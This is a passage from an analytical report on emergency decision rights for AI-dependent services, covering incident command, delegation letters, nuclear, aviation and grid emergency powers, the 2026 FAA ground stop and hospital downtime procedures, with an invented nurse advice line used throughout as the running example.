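For electricity, Perez cites standards on responding to and recovering from cyber incidents, which are mostly about restoring systems. For banks, Perez cites a handbook for examiners. The claim seems to understate the law outside the United States, since the EU's resilience rules for finance already cover AI, as do the UK's, according to Shelby. But a bank could satisfy those rules by switching to a second AI model, so Perez is right that they do not require banks to manage without AI.

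To fill the gap, Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the people they serve a duty to sustain essential services when AI is interrupted. They would have to provide only a minimum service, such as triaging patients, authorizing payments or maintaining water supplies, and rules for each sector would set the level. The advice line's minimum might be to answer every call about chest pain or breathing trouble within two minutes, using nurses and printed cards. If the finance director then tried to cut the nursing budget below what that required, the medical director could object that the cut was unlawful as well as unwise.

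The main argument against the duty is its cost, which Perez does not estimate. Suppose the advice line needs thirty nurses to meet its minimum, but the AI leaves enough daily work for only ten. The other twenty must wait for a failure that may come once in several years, or do other work they can drop at short notice. The health service might save more lives by employing them in a busy clinic. A low minimum would cost less, but managers under pressure might come to treat it as the target.

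A critic could also argue that general rules are enough. Hospitals already have to cope with power cuts and cyberattacks, and they could rely on the same nurses and cards when an AI fails. Under a separate duty for AI, managers might have to decide whether a broken login system counted as an AI interruption. Shelby reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write AI-specific rules because it thinks the technology changes too quickly.

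But general rules tend to define failure as downtime, which misses systems that keep running while their performance declines unnoticed. Shelby adds that the teams who check whether an AI is fair and accurate seldom share a register with those who plan for outages, so an AI can pass every check and still have no fallback. These gaps are a good reason to add AI to each sector's existing rules, with a minimum for accuracy as well as for hours of service. Adding to existing rules would probably cost less than creating a separate duty, and Perez already wants sectoral rules to set the levels. The rules would also have to name who decides, during an emergency, that the service may drop to its minimum.

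## Who decides under an incident command system?

The incident command system puts one person, the incident commander, in charge of the response to an emergency. Local, state and federal agencies developed it in the 1970s to fight fires in California. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later made it part of a national system, which it published in 2004 and revised in 2008 and 2017, according to FEMA's *Course Introduction*. Some departments must use the incident command system, and the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) cites a legal duty to do so.

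### One commander and a few objectives

FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) divides the work into command, operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. The commander is responsible for any function they don't delegate. If the nurses on the hypothetical advice line begin to distrust its model at 3 am, the duty manager who takes command starts with every function, from directing the nurses to phoning the provider, and delegates functions as people arrive.

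Everyday rank doesn't determine who commands during an incident. In a course for senior officials, the Idaho Office of Emergency Management (2021) warns that a "chief" may not hold that title during an incident. The duty manager might therefore command while a senior doctor, who normally outranks the manager, serves as clinical lead.

The commander sets the objectives. According to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*, these must be specific, measurable, attainable and within the commander's authority. FEMA's example is to establish a perimeter around the incident within 45 minutes. On the advice line, an objective might be for a nurse to answer every call about chest pain within two minutes, starting at 4 am. "Repair the model by 4 am" would be a poor objective, because only the provider can repair it.

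FEMA also ranks the commander's priorities, with life safety first, then stabilizing the incident, then protecting property. This ranking helps a great deal at a chemical spill but less on the advice line, where a long queue and a model that may be unreliable both threaten lives, and the commander still has to compare the two risks.

A commander can supervise only so many people. The training firm EMSICS says the best ratio is one supervisor to five subordinates, but adds that some work needs a very different one. If the line called in thirty nurses, it might need five of them to lead the other 25, and those five would take few calls. A staffing plan that counts all thirty as call-takers would overestimate how many calls the human queue can handle.

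Command can also change hands, but only at a definite time that the outgoing and incoming commanders agree on and announce to everyone else. They first assess the situation together and go through a standard briefing form. Even a specialist team that arrives to help does not always take over. These rules would discourage a chief executive who dials in at 6 am from giving orders without formally taking command. For an AI failure, the briefing would also have to cover which mode is running, who accepted its risk and until when, and which ambulance requests are unfinished.

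### What a delegation of authority contains

An incident commander may already have enough authority under existing laws, policies and procedures. A fire chief's job description, for example, probably covers taking command at a burning building. If an incident requires more authority than the commander has, an elected official or the head of the agency must delegate it, preferably in writing. In private industry, FEMA assigns the power to delegate to the chief executive. The executive still answers for the outcome because, according to FEMA's *Lesson 3*, responsibility cannot be delegated.

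A duty manager on the advice line probably has the authority to call in extra nurses but not to accept more missed heart attacks, and taking the title of incident commander doesn't change that. Unless a policy or delegation lets the commander accept reduced AI capability, they can organize the whole response but must call someone else to make that decision.

According to FEMA, a delegation of authority should set out the commander's legal and financial powers and their limits, the agency's priorities, and the political concerns the commander should know about. It should also explain when to report, how to deal with the public and how to keep evaluating the incident, and state what the commander must achieve before handing over or leaving. The guide also lists geographical limits, deadlines and the possible consequences of the commander's own actions.

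FEMA's two sample letters are much looser than these lists. One gives the commander full authority within agency policy and names someone to stand in for the official who signed it. The other authorizes "all available mitigation methods", with spending in proportion to what is at stake. Such broad wording may suit a wildfire, where the official can't foresee which methods an experienced commander will need. On the advice line, the same wording would permit a weaker model that nobody has tested on children's symptoms. Neither letter has a place to state how much worse the service is allowed to become.

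A letter for the advice line might let the commander use the older model for up to four hours, provided that nurses take every call about chest pain or breathing trouble. It might allow £20,000 for agency nurses and require a call to the medical director, or a named deputy, if the average wait passes ten minutes. It could not let the commander close the minor-illness service if that needs the funder's consent, because the chief executive can't delegate a power the line doesn't have. These figures are invented, and a real letter would need clinical evidence for each limit. A wildfire team can collect its letter at a briefing when it arrives, but the chief executive would have to sign the advice line's letter in advance because callers with chest pain can't wait.

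### When several organizations share the decision

A reduced mode on the advice line also affects the ambulance service. If the line switches to its cautious printed cards, ambulances are called out more often and patients elsewhere wait longer, so the people running the line would be accepting a risk partly on those patients' behalf.

The American system deals with this through unified command. Each agency with legal, geographical or functional responsibility for the incident appoints a representative, and together they agree on one set of objectives. No agency gives up its authority or accountability. Their first meeting is short and private. Each representative explains what their organization cannot do, and then they settle priorities, costs and who will run operations. Unified command depends on agreement, so if the ambulance service refuses the extra call-outs, the advice line's representative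 can't overrule it.

In Britain, each organization keeps its own chain of command. JESIP's *Joint Doctrine* (2024), the emergency services' shared guide to working together, describes three levels of command based on people's roles in the incident, not their rank. A strategic commander has overall authority on the organization's behalf and sets its strategy. A tactical commander turns the strategy into a plan, and operational commanders carry it out at or near the scene. In a large incident, the strategic commanders meet in a coordinating group, which the police usually chair when lives are in immediate danger. The group agrees on a joint strategy but cannot give orders to its members.

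The British command levels suit decisions to accept reduced AI capability fairly well, because the strategic commander, who speaks for the organization, can set limits for the tactical commander. On the advice line, the medical director could be the strategic commander and the duty manager the tactical one. But the tactical commander will probably be in place first and may have to set priorities before there is a strategy, so here too the medical director would have to set the limits before an emergency.

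British commanders make joint decisions using the Joint Decision Model, a repeating cycle of five steps centred on saving lives and reducing harm. On the advice line, the commander would first gather information, which might include nurses' reports that the AI model rated three chest-pain calls too low. The commander would then assess the risk and form a working strategy, perhaps that nurses take all such calls for now. The third step is to check the relevant powers and policies, including whether the delegation covers the older AI model. The commander next considers the options, using JESIP's criteria of suitability, feasibility and acceptability. Sending every call to a nurse would not be feasible if two nurses faced 300 callers. Finally, the commander acts, reviews the result and repeats the cycle.

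Before acting, commanders must also ask whether the benefits justify "the risks that would be accepted". This makes acceptance an explicit question, which it isn't in FEMA's sample letters. JESIP also warns that failing to decide can lead to deaths. If one organization's actions create a hazard for another, the two must find a way to reduce it, so the line should tell the ambulance service about the printed cards before using them.

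### Incident command in software

Many companies that run large online services now appoint an incident commander during an outage. The commander usually leaves repairs to other engineers and concentrates on who is doing what, what to try next and whom to tell. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, adapted FEMA's incident command system for attacks on industrial control systems, working with the US cybersecurity agency and response teams from more than 60 member companies.

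The incident commander's role carries over easily to finding a fault in an AI service, but less easily to accepting the risk of a fallback. Engineers routinely undo a faulty update by returning to the previous version, and they are right to do it fast. Moving a medical advice line to last year's model is a clinical decision, but it looks like the same operation, so an incident commander from the software team might order it within minutes without realizing the difference.

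FEMA's structure can lead to a similar mistake. *NIMS Change Information and Communications Technology Branch* (Riecker, 2022), written by an emergency-management practitioner, describes a FEMA draft that places information technology within logistics. Logistics supports responders with radios, food, vehicles and the like, while operations provides services to the public. Placing IT in logistics makes sense when computers only help people do the work, but a triage model does the work itself, so its loss belongs with operations, under whoever is directing the care of callers.

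### Who decides what on the advice line

The table shows one way to divide the decisions. It assumes that the chief executive has signed a delegation like the one above.

| Role | Decides | Must ask someone else about |
|---|---|---|
| Technical lead | Where the fault lies and how to carry out a switch | Whether the switch is safe for callers |
| Clinical lead | Which errors matter most and which callers need a nurse | Extra staff and money |
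| Incident commander | The objectives, the mode within the agreed limits and when to review it | Any mode or length of time outside those limits |
| Executive (chief executive or medical director) | The limits beforehand and any exceptions on the night | Anything that needs a funder's or regulator's consent |

The hardest disagreements will probably be between the commander and the clinical lead, who may think the older model unsafe for small children when 300 people are already waiting. It seems better for the commander to decide within the limits, after hearing the clinical lead, and for the clinical lead to have a direct line to the medical director. An organization could instead give the clinical lead a veto over particular modes, but vetoing the older model would leave more callers in the queue, so the clinical lead would have to weigh that danger too.

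The provider doesn't appear in the table because the commander can't give it orders. The provider may have hundreds of customers affected by the same fault and its own incident commander, who has no reason to put one advice line first. If a government has ordered the model's withdrawal, even the provider's commander can't restore it.

The provider fits better as an assisting agency than as a member of a unified command. FEMA uses the term for an agency that supplies services or staff to the agency directly responsible for the incident. In principle the provider could join the command, since it has a functional part in the service, but that would give it a say in the objectives, and a company worried about its liability might prefer the line to keep using the model. The contract could require the provider to send an engineer to the line's incident calls to explain what has changed and how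 long a repair might take. The commander would still set the time limit for waiting.

### Does incident command work?

The evidence is thin for such a widely used system. In *The Incident Command System*, Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied how one fire department used it, and built their explanation from what they found there instead of testing a theory. They found that a formal hierarchy could be flexible, at a time when many managers thought loose, temporary organizations coped best with turbulent conditions. Firefighters could rapidly change the structure, improvise within limits and maintain a shared understanding of the fire. Decisions sometimes passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, even though the formal ranks stayed the same. Because the study covered only one experienced department, it can help explain how the system succeeds but doesn't measure how often it does.

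In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) drew on nine disasters to which FEMA had sent its urban search and rescue teams. They found the incident command system useful for a range of emergency work, but it worked best when the responders already formed a community and the tasks were routine for them. They concluded that FEMA's attempt to organize all disaster management around it would probably not succeed as intended. Search and rescue teams are highly trained, so the system is likely to be even more limited for people who have never practised.

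A commentary in the trade publication FireRescue1 objects more broadly that the national system assumes people can predict and control disasters, when often they can't. *Emergency Incident Management*, a later study of fire and emergency services, examines how far such a system enables or constrains flexibility.

Defenders can reply that many failures come from too little training. A Johns Hopkins review of Baltimore's response to the unrest of April 2015, described in Domestic Preparedness, found deficiencies in how the city trained for and used incident command, and recommended that the police apply its principles more fully. That supports the defenders, but it also supports Buck and colleagues, since a system that needs so much practice will work poorly wherever people don't get that practice.

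The advice line meets some of these conditions. Its nurses, engineers and managers work together every day, so incident command should suit them better than it suits strangers at a disaster. But once the model has handled most calls for a year or two, working without it is no longer routine. An exercise limited to command roles would not test this. The nurses would have to take real or simulated calls without the model, and the commander would have to choose a mode while the queue grew.

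Incident command also does little until somebody takes command. A fire chief arrives because someone has seen smoke, but a model can degrade without any obvious sign. A line with an excellent command structure could run a failing model for weeks because nobody had a reason to activate that structure.

### Government plans for AI crises

Governments face the same question on a larger scale. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that states need to know in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. They ask what a government would have to be able to do in many scenarios, rather than predicting which crisis is most likely.

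In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 such capabilities. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most strategies a government might adopt. The team made the ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, and they treat the exact ranking as tentative.

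On decision rights, Mengesha and colleagues advise naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis beforehand and checking the government's working contacts with AI laboratories, deployers and vendors. They base this advice on the pilot and on research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that responders built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid pandemic rather than before them. Britain assesses its national response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body in charge of working out what AI crises would require across departments.

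Naming a lead institution would settle who acts for the state, but not who accepts reduced capability in a hospital. The framework sets no triggers for action, and its four kinds of crisis all concern AI that causes harm or helps someone cause it. The framework could also make losing a model more likely. When the team counted only response capabilities that could decide the outcome, containing AI already in use ranked highest, at 32% of scenarios, while mobilizing institutions fell to 4%.

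Containing an AI system may make it unavailable to the services that depend on it. The framework could count this as a side effect, but its three-point scale is too coarse to show whether an advice line has two or thirty nurses on shift. Before cutting off a model, the lead institution would need to know whom to phone at each critical service, and that person would need the authority to put the service into a reduced mode.

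## When may the person on shift decide alone?

The one person with authority to put a service into a reduced mode may be asleep or on a plane. A delegation letter helps only if it covers the problem that arises. Nuclear plants, airlines and electricity grids faced this difficulty long before AI, and each gives a specific person on duty the authority to act first and explain afterwards.

### The senior operator at a nuclear plant

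A US nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence contains technical specifications, which state, for example, how many cooling pumps must work and how long the plant may keep running if one fails. Operators normally have to follow these specifications exactly. But nobody can write rules for every accident, and following the specifications could occasionally make an accident worse.

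A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect people adequately or equally well can be "immediately apparent". This last condition is fairly lenient, because it depends on what the operators could readily see at the time. If an investigator later finds a better option, that doesn't prove they broke the rule.

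Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* describes the senior operator as the lowest-ranking person who may approve it. The choice makes sense because a senior operator is always there and can see the instruments, while a higher-ranking vice-president at home can't. Federal rules require a senior operator on site whenever there is fuel in a reactor, and in the control room whenever the reactor is running. Senior operators must also hold a personal NRC licence, according to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. They must pass a written exam and an operating test to get it, and the NRC can take it away.

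The plant must tell the NRC about the departure as soon as practical, and within an hour at most, then submit a written report within 60 days.

The senior operator can use the emergency power alone to protect the public, but not to avoid commercial inconvenience. If a plant breaches a specification in a minor way and obeying the rules would force a shutdown that makes nobody safer, it needs the NRC's agreement to keep running. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* sets out a separate process in which the regulator decides whether to hold off enforcing the rule. An AI service could divide authority the same way. A bank whose fraud model has failed might let a shift manager block suspicious payments at once, but require a call to an executive before anyone loosens the checks to save sales.

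The NRC kept the same emergency test in its newer licensing rules, known as Part 53 (eCFR), but under these rules a "generally licensed reactor operator" may also give the approval. These operators work at certain plants with simpler safety needs and do not apply to the NRC for individual licences.

### The captain's emergency power

The equivalent rule for pilots, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. For example, a captain with smoke in the cabin can descend without waiting for permission, but can't ignore air traffic control for the rest of the flight.

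The pilot must send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. Requirements are stricter for airline captains, who must keep air traffic control and their airline's dispatch centre informed during the emergency and report any departure from the rules within ten days of returning to their home base.

Airline rules also settle in advance who decides when the captain can't be reached. Dispatchers plan and follow flights from the ground, and one who learns of an emergency must normally find out what the captain has decided. A dispatcher who can't reach the captain must declare the emergency and take whatever action seems necessary.

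Pilots can't use the emergency power to excuse their own carelessness. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, has rejected this defence from pilots who created the emergency themselves. A similar principle would stop an executive who had cut the advice line's nursing staff from pleading an emergency when there were too few nurses.

### Faults that an airline accepts in advance

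Most broken equipment on an airliner isn't an emergency. Captains use a minimum equipment list, which states what may be broken when the plane takes off. The FAA publishes a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline then writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser, and the FAA approves it. Any equipment that affects the plane's airworthiness and isn't on the list must work.

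An entry lists how many of an item the plane has, how many must work, any precautions, and a repair deadline, usually three, ten or 120 days.

Suppose an airliner's weather radar fails as the plane lands on a Monday evening. The crew records the fault, and a mechanic checks the list and puts a label beside the radar controls. If the entry allows ten days, counted from Tuesday, the airline must repair the radar by the end of Thursday of the following week. The plane can fly on Tuesday, when the forecast is clear, but Wednesday's forecast shows thunderstorms along the route. Federal rules forbid an airline to dispatch a plane into such weather without a working radar if it will fly at night or by instruments, and airliners nearly always fly by instruments. The plane must wait or take another route. Nobody has to judge on Wednesday how much the radar matters, because the regulator and the airline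 decided that long before.

The captain can still refuse the flight on Tuesday. The captain and the dispatcher must both sign the release, and they may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. This second check matters because lists mostly treat faults one at a time. A captain facing a long night flight over the ocean might reasonably refuse a plane with both a broken radar and a broken generator, even though each fault is acceptable alone.

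### The grid operator's authority to cut power

Electricity grid operators sometimes have to cut power to some customers to keep it on for the rest, which they call load shedding. An overloaded power line can switch off automatically, which shifts its load onto other lines and overloads them too. The operator may have only minutes to stop this.

In the United States, mandatory reliability standards require the companies that run transmission lines to keep their part of the grid reliable, by acting themselves or by instructing others. Power plants and local utilities must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. An earlier standard explicitly required companies to give their operators the responsibility and authority to act in real time, and many utilities displayed a signed letter in the control room as proof.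 An operator who had to phone an executive before cutting power might not act in time to keep the grid reliable.

The blackout of August 14, 2003 shows why operators need the authority to decide alone and protection when they use it. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working that afternoon without the operators noticing, and several lines then failed. A US-Canadian government task force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented if someone had cut 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before one particular line failed. Nobody did, and about 50 million people lost power.

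An operator who had cut that power would have angered many people in Cleveland, and nobody would have known that the cut had prevented a much larger blackout. The task force therefore recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to say publicly that doing so isn't a sign of operator failure. But FirstEnergy's operators didn't understand how bad things were, so protection alone would probably not have prevented the blackout. If the AI degrades silently, the advice line's staff could also fail to see how bad things are.

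The standards also require companies to give their operators authority to approve planned maintenance on the communication and monitoring systems the operators depend on. A similar rule would suit AI services well. On the advice line, it would let the nurse in charge refuse a model update on a busy Friday evening.

### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

On a Friday afternoon in November 2026, the FAA grounded every departing flight in the United States. Its official account, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, puts the technical problem at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and describes the stop as a precaution. A statement that day, quoted in full in *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026), attributed the stop to communication problems at several of the centres that control planes between airports.

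Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told Congress on December 1 that the agency issued the stop but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy made the decision. According to Bedford, Duffy told the team, "If you're not 100% that it's safe, do what you need to do" (Mitchell, 2026, *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*). This sounds more like permission for the staff to decide, with a promise to support them, than an order. CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026) reports that President Trump learned of the stop within 30 minutes after it began, so the FAA evidently did not wait for the White House.

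Bedford testified that the FAA knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed, and did not yet know the cause. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bedford said the technician forced the change through despite a fault in the fibre-optic line, which set off a flood of signals across the network. L3Harris (2026) emphasizes an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. The accounts differ on how much to blame the technician, but both describe a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network.

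Officials did not link the failure to AI, although the FAA had expanded an AI tool for planning air traffic nationwide three days earlier. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* identifies the FAA's use of the same network for backup communications as a design weakness. The agency therefore had no independent fallback. It could have tried to run fewer flights, but controllers would still have needed the failing network to manage them.

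The stop lasted more than four hours according to Roda and about five according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026), and some travellers were stranded for days. It was only the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

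The decision was made at a higher level than the FAA's written procedure requires. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* assigns national stops to the agency's Command Center, which must first evaluate less restrictive measures. It must also tell controllers and airlines the reason, when to expect an update and how likely an extension is. A local air traffic facility can start a smaller stop alone if the affected facilities are wholly within its area and it expects the problem to last no more than 30 minutes. It must notify the Command Center first and get permission to extend the stop. This is a useful pattern for AI services because the person on shift can make small, brief reductions alone, while anything larger or longer goes to someone with a wider view.

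A full halt to departures made sense for the FAA because planes are safe at the gate. Controllers still had to land the planes already in the air, under worse conditions, and Mitchell's newspaper, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, reported that they landed 3,500 during the outage. A bank could likewise pause new loans while it completes payments already under way. The advice line could pause advice on minor illness, but a caller with chest pain can't safely wait.

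### What these powers have in common

Each industry names a role and states when that person may act. It also limits the action and requires the person to tell someone.

| Who may act | When | Limit | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior operator at a nuclear plant | The public needs immediate protection and no adequate permitted action is apparent | Reasonable action | The NRC, within an hour |
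| Pilot | An in-flight emergency needs immediate action | Only as far as the emergency requires | The FAA, on request or within a deadline for airlines |
| Captain and dispatcher | The fault is on the list and both think the flight is safe | The listed precautions and repair deadline | Mechanics and later crews, through the plane's log |
| Grid operator | The grid's reliability is under threat | The operator's own part of the grid | Federal authorities, after a large cut |
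| Local air traffic facility | The affected facilities are all within its area | 30 minutes, unless the Command Center agrees to more | The Command Center, beforehand |

The advice line could write such a rule. If two nurses independently report that the model has rated chest pain too low, the nurse in charge might be allowed to send all chest-pain calls to nurses for an hour, but would have to phone the medical director immediately. If neither the director nor a named deputy answered within ten minutes, the nurse in charge could extend the hour until one of them did, much as a dispatcher can act when the captain is out of reach. These numbers are invented, and the line would need evidence to set real ones.

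### Who would qualify, and for which faults

Even under this rule, the person on shift would lack much of the support that exists in the older industries. The nurse is licensed to judge a patient's symptoms, but not to run an AI service or decide whether an older model is safe to use while 300 people wait. The engineer on duty probably has no licence at all.

The line could create its own qualification and require each nurse in charge to practise running a shift without the model. This would help, but it would be weaker than an NRC licence, because the employer that awarded it would also want the line to stay open. An outside body would be a better judge of whether someone was ready.

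AI services also lack an approved list of acceptable faults. One entry might cover the model losing access to callers' medical records. The phone line could continue for twelve hours if the model asks every caller about medicines and a nurse takes calls from anyone over 75. Another entry might cover the loss of one language. Airlines' experience suggests that each entry should also state which other faults rule it out, since losing access to records might be acceptable with the current model but not with an older one.

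A list works well for losses that staff can see, such as a failed radar, but not for silent degradation. For that, the nurse needs something closer to the captain's emergency power, which allows action on a reasonable suspicion. A list for an AI model would also go out of date quickly, because an update could change which faults matter.

The provider could draft a master list, since it sees faults across all its customers, and each deployer could tighten it for its own callers. But the provider has an interest in declaring faults acceptable. The FAA checks for this in aviation, though no regulator has the same job for triage models.

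### Protection for decisions made in good faith

Staff may hesitate to use authority they clearly have if they expect to be punished for using it. If the nurse in charge takes calls away from the model and someone dies in the queue, the log will show who made the decision. If the nurse does nothing and the model misses a heart attack, people will probably blame the model. So doing nothing is safer for the nurse, even when it isn't safer for callers.

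Aviation reduces this fear in two ways. The emergency rule makes a justified departure from the rules lawful. And if a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days, the FAA will generally waive its penalty. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

The advice line could promise not to discipline anyone who acts in good faith within the written limits and reports it at once. The promise should cover a reasonable decision to wait as well as a decision to switch, or staff will learn to switch every time. It should exclude recklessness and concealment. The nurse would still have to explain the decision, and the executives would still be accountable for the limits they set.

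An employer can't make this promise for a court or a nursing regulator, and it can't waive the law. If a nurse on a line in the EU kept a suspect model running to avoid a dangerous queue, the line could breach the AI Act's duty to suspend, which has no exception like section 50.54(x).

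## How do hospitals decide to move to downtime procedures?

Hospitals have far more experience with computer outages than with AI outages. Nearly every American hospital keeps its patients' histories, test results and drug orders in an electronic health record system, which eventually goes down. Staff then follow a downtime procedure, the hospital's written method for continuing care without a computer system. Whoever starts the procedure accepts slower and more error-prone care on the hospital's behalf, much as the medical director of the invented advice line would by moving callers to a weaker model.

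### What federal rules leave to the hospital

HIPAA requires hospitals to plan how they will back up and restore patient data in an emergency. Medicare's emergency rule requires delegations of authority, succession plans and two exercises a year. Under Medicare's guidance for inspectors, at least one qualified person should hold written authority to act when the administrator is away. Neither rule specifies who declares a downtime or how badly a system must perform before they can declare one.

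ONC, the federal office for health technology, gives more detail in its voluntary self-assessment guides, called SAFER. *Contingency Planning* (2025), the guide on downtime, recommends a written policy on when to call a downtime, who will lead the clinical and technical responses, and how everyone will be told. Each hospital decides who fills those roles. Every unit should keep a paper copy of the policy and enough forms for eight hours, and the hospital should hold an unannounced drill at least once a year. Large hospitals should also have a backup site that can run the whole record, and should ideally switch to it before an unplanned failure has lasted two hours. That deadline is a trigger, a condition set in advance that starts a move to a reduced mode or requires someone to decide on one.

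ONC also counts an unacceptably slow system as downtime. Slowness is dangerous because people press keys again while they wait, and the computer may save the extra keystrokes and enter them in whatever form opens next. To measure response time, ONC suggests placing an order for a fictitious patient and having a program look it up every minute. The hospital could declare a "functional" downtime whenever the average response time over an hour exceeds five seconds or is more than three standard deviations above the usual average.

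This precedent is useful for AI because it lets a hospital treat a system as down while it is still running. A hospital could test a triage model the same way, by giving it invented patient cases whose correct urgency is known and counting a run of wrong answers as downtime. The test would catch a broken model quickly, but it would be much less likely to catch one that has become worse with real patients while still handling the invented cases well. Staff might need weeks of patient outcomes to notice that decline.

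### A night at ECU Health

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in eastern North Carolina, was a customer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed timeline of ECU Health's response.

CrowdStrike released the update at 12:09 am local time. ECU staff began reporting crashed computers at 1:30, and the reports reached the IT department at 1:38. Under ECU's policy, an IT team first checks such reports, and then the IT executive on call decides whether the fault is a critical outage. That executive did not hear about the crashes until 3:40. By 4:45 the department had traced them to CrowdStrike, and at 5:30 the command centre for the whole organization opened. Between 6 and 7 am, clinical informaticists, who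 work between the medical and technical staff, arrived at the hospitals to help. Most employees learned of the command centres from an email at 8:20.

It therefore took more than two hours for the problem to reach the person with authority to declare it critical, and four for the command centre to open. Dennis and colleagues, who all work at ECU, call the late notification a missed opportunity.

The IT executive in effect decides when the leaders responsible for patient care join the response, because a critical rating opens a conference line, alerts the executives who run the affected hospitals and sets up command centres there. ECU rates each fault by its urgency and by how many people it affects. A fault of critical urgency gets a critical rating if it affects several users, but a fault of high urgency gets one only if it affects a whole hospital or more. If an AI model that warns of sepsis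 began missing cases on three wards while every screen looked normal, an engineer could easily rate the urgency as high rather than critical, and the command centres would not be set up.

ECU was also fortunate. About 60% of its 14,500 devices crashed, but the health record kept running, partly because few people were using it overnight, which left many of its servers idle. Nurses could often use recently issued phones to give medicines. ECU reports minimal disruption, though this is its own assessment and includes no data on patient outcomes.

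Afterwards, ECU planned a new command structure for its IT department, with an incident commander, an executive lead and five other leads. None of these roles is clinical, as is natural for an IT department, so hospital executives make the clinical decisions and the executive lead has to keep them informed. Following ONC's advice to also name someone in charge on the clinical side would make that communication more reliable.

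Staff can be slow to recognize a failure even when its cause is simple. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), from a safety organization for academic hospitals, includes a vice-president's account of a power line that melted under a concrete floor one holiday weekend. Backup batteries kept parts of the network running, so staff needed half an hour to grasp the extent of the failure. Then the batteries ran out, and the electronic health record and the communications network went down together. Senior leaders were scattered across the state and coordinated by text message on a service that did not depend on the hospital's servers.

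### Moving the wards to paper

Once someone has declared a downtime, staff on each ward switch to the ward's paper forms, labels and wristbands, which some hospitals keep ready on a cart. If the hospital has a read-only copy of the record, staff can still look up a patient's history. New patients get temporary numbers. The switch works best if everyone makes it at once, because a doctor who is still logged in may send an electronic order to a pharmacist who is already working on paper. AMC PSO therefore advises hospitals to plan how to get everyone to log off in time. Fewer staff remember paper charts each year, and AMC PSO also advises pairing those who do with younger colleagues.

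Switching to paper does not by itself reduce the amount of work. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) examined a 300-bed hospital that lost every computer system for about 48 hours in a 2016 ransomware attack and took another 48 hours to restore them all. Its laboratory normally ran with little human effort, but during the outage technicians had to copy every order and result by hand. In interviews with 17 employees there and at a sister hospital, laboratory staff complained that doctors kept ordering the full range of tests.

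Eleven of 15 common tests took longer during downtime, and the average time across all 15 rose by 20 minutes, or 62%. That figure comes from very few downtime records. It also leaves out the time taken to get finished results to doctors, which staff rarely recorded. Judging from the interviews, the full delays ran to several hours. The hospital had moved to a reduced mode, but nobody had effectively told doctors to order only urgent tests. A laboratory manager could ask them to, but an instruction from the command centre would have more authority.

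### Postponing surgery and diverting ambulances

AMC PSO assigns a hospital's patient-safety staff to evaluate whether to limit services or cancel elective procedures. Senior executives in the command centre usually make the decision, with advice from surgeons and anaesthetists. Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire, for example, postponed elective care during an outage in November 2026, according to DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026).

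Continuing with surgery during a short failure may be reasonable. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of earlier research, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery. These average increases are modest, but they are a poor guide to the rare operation in which a missing scan matters a great deal.

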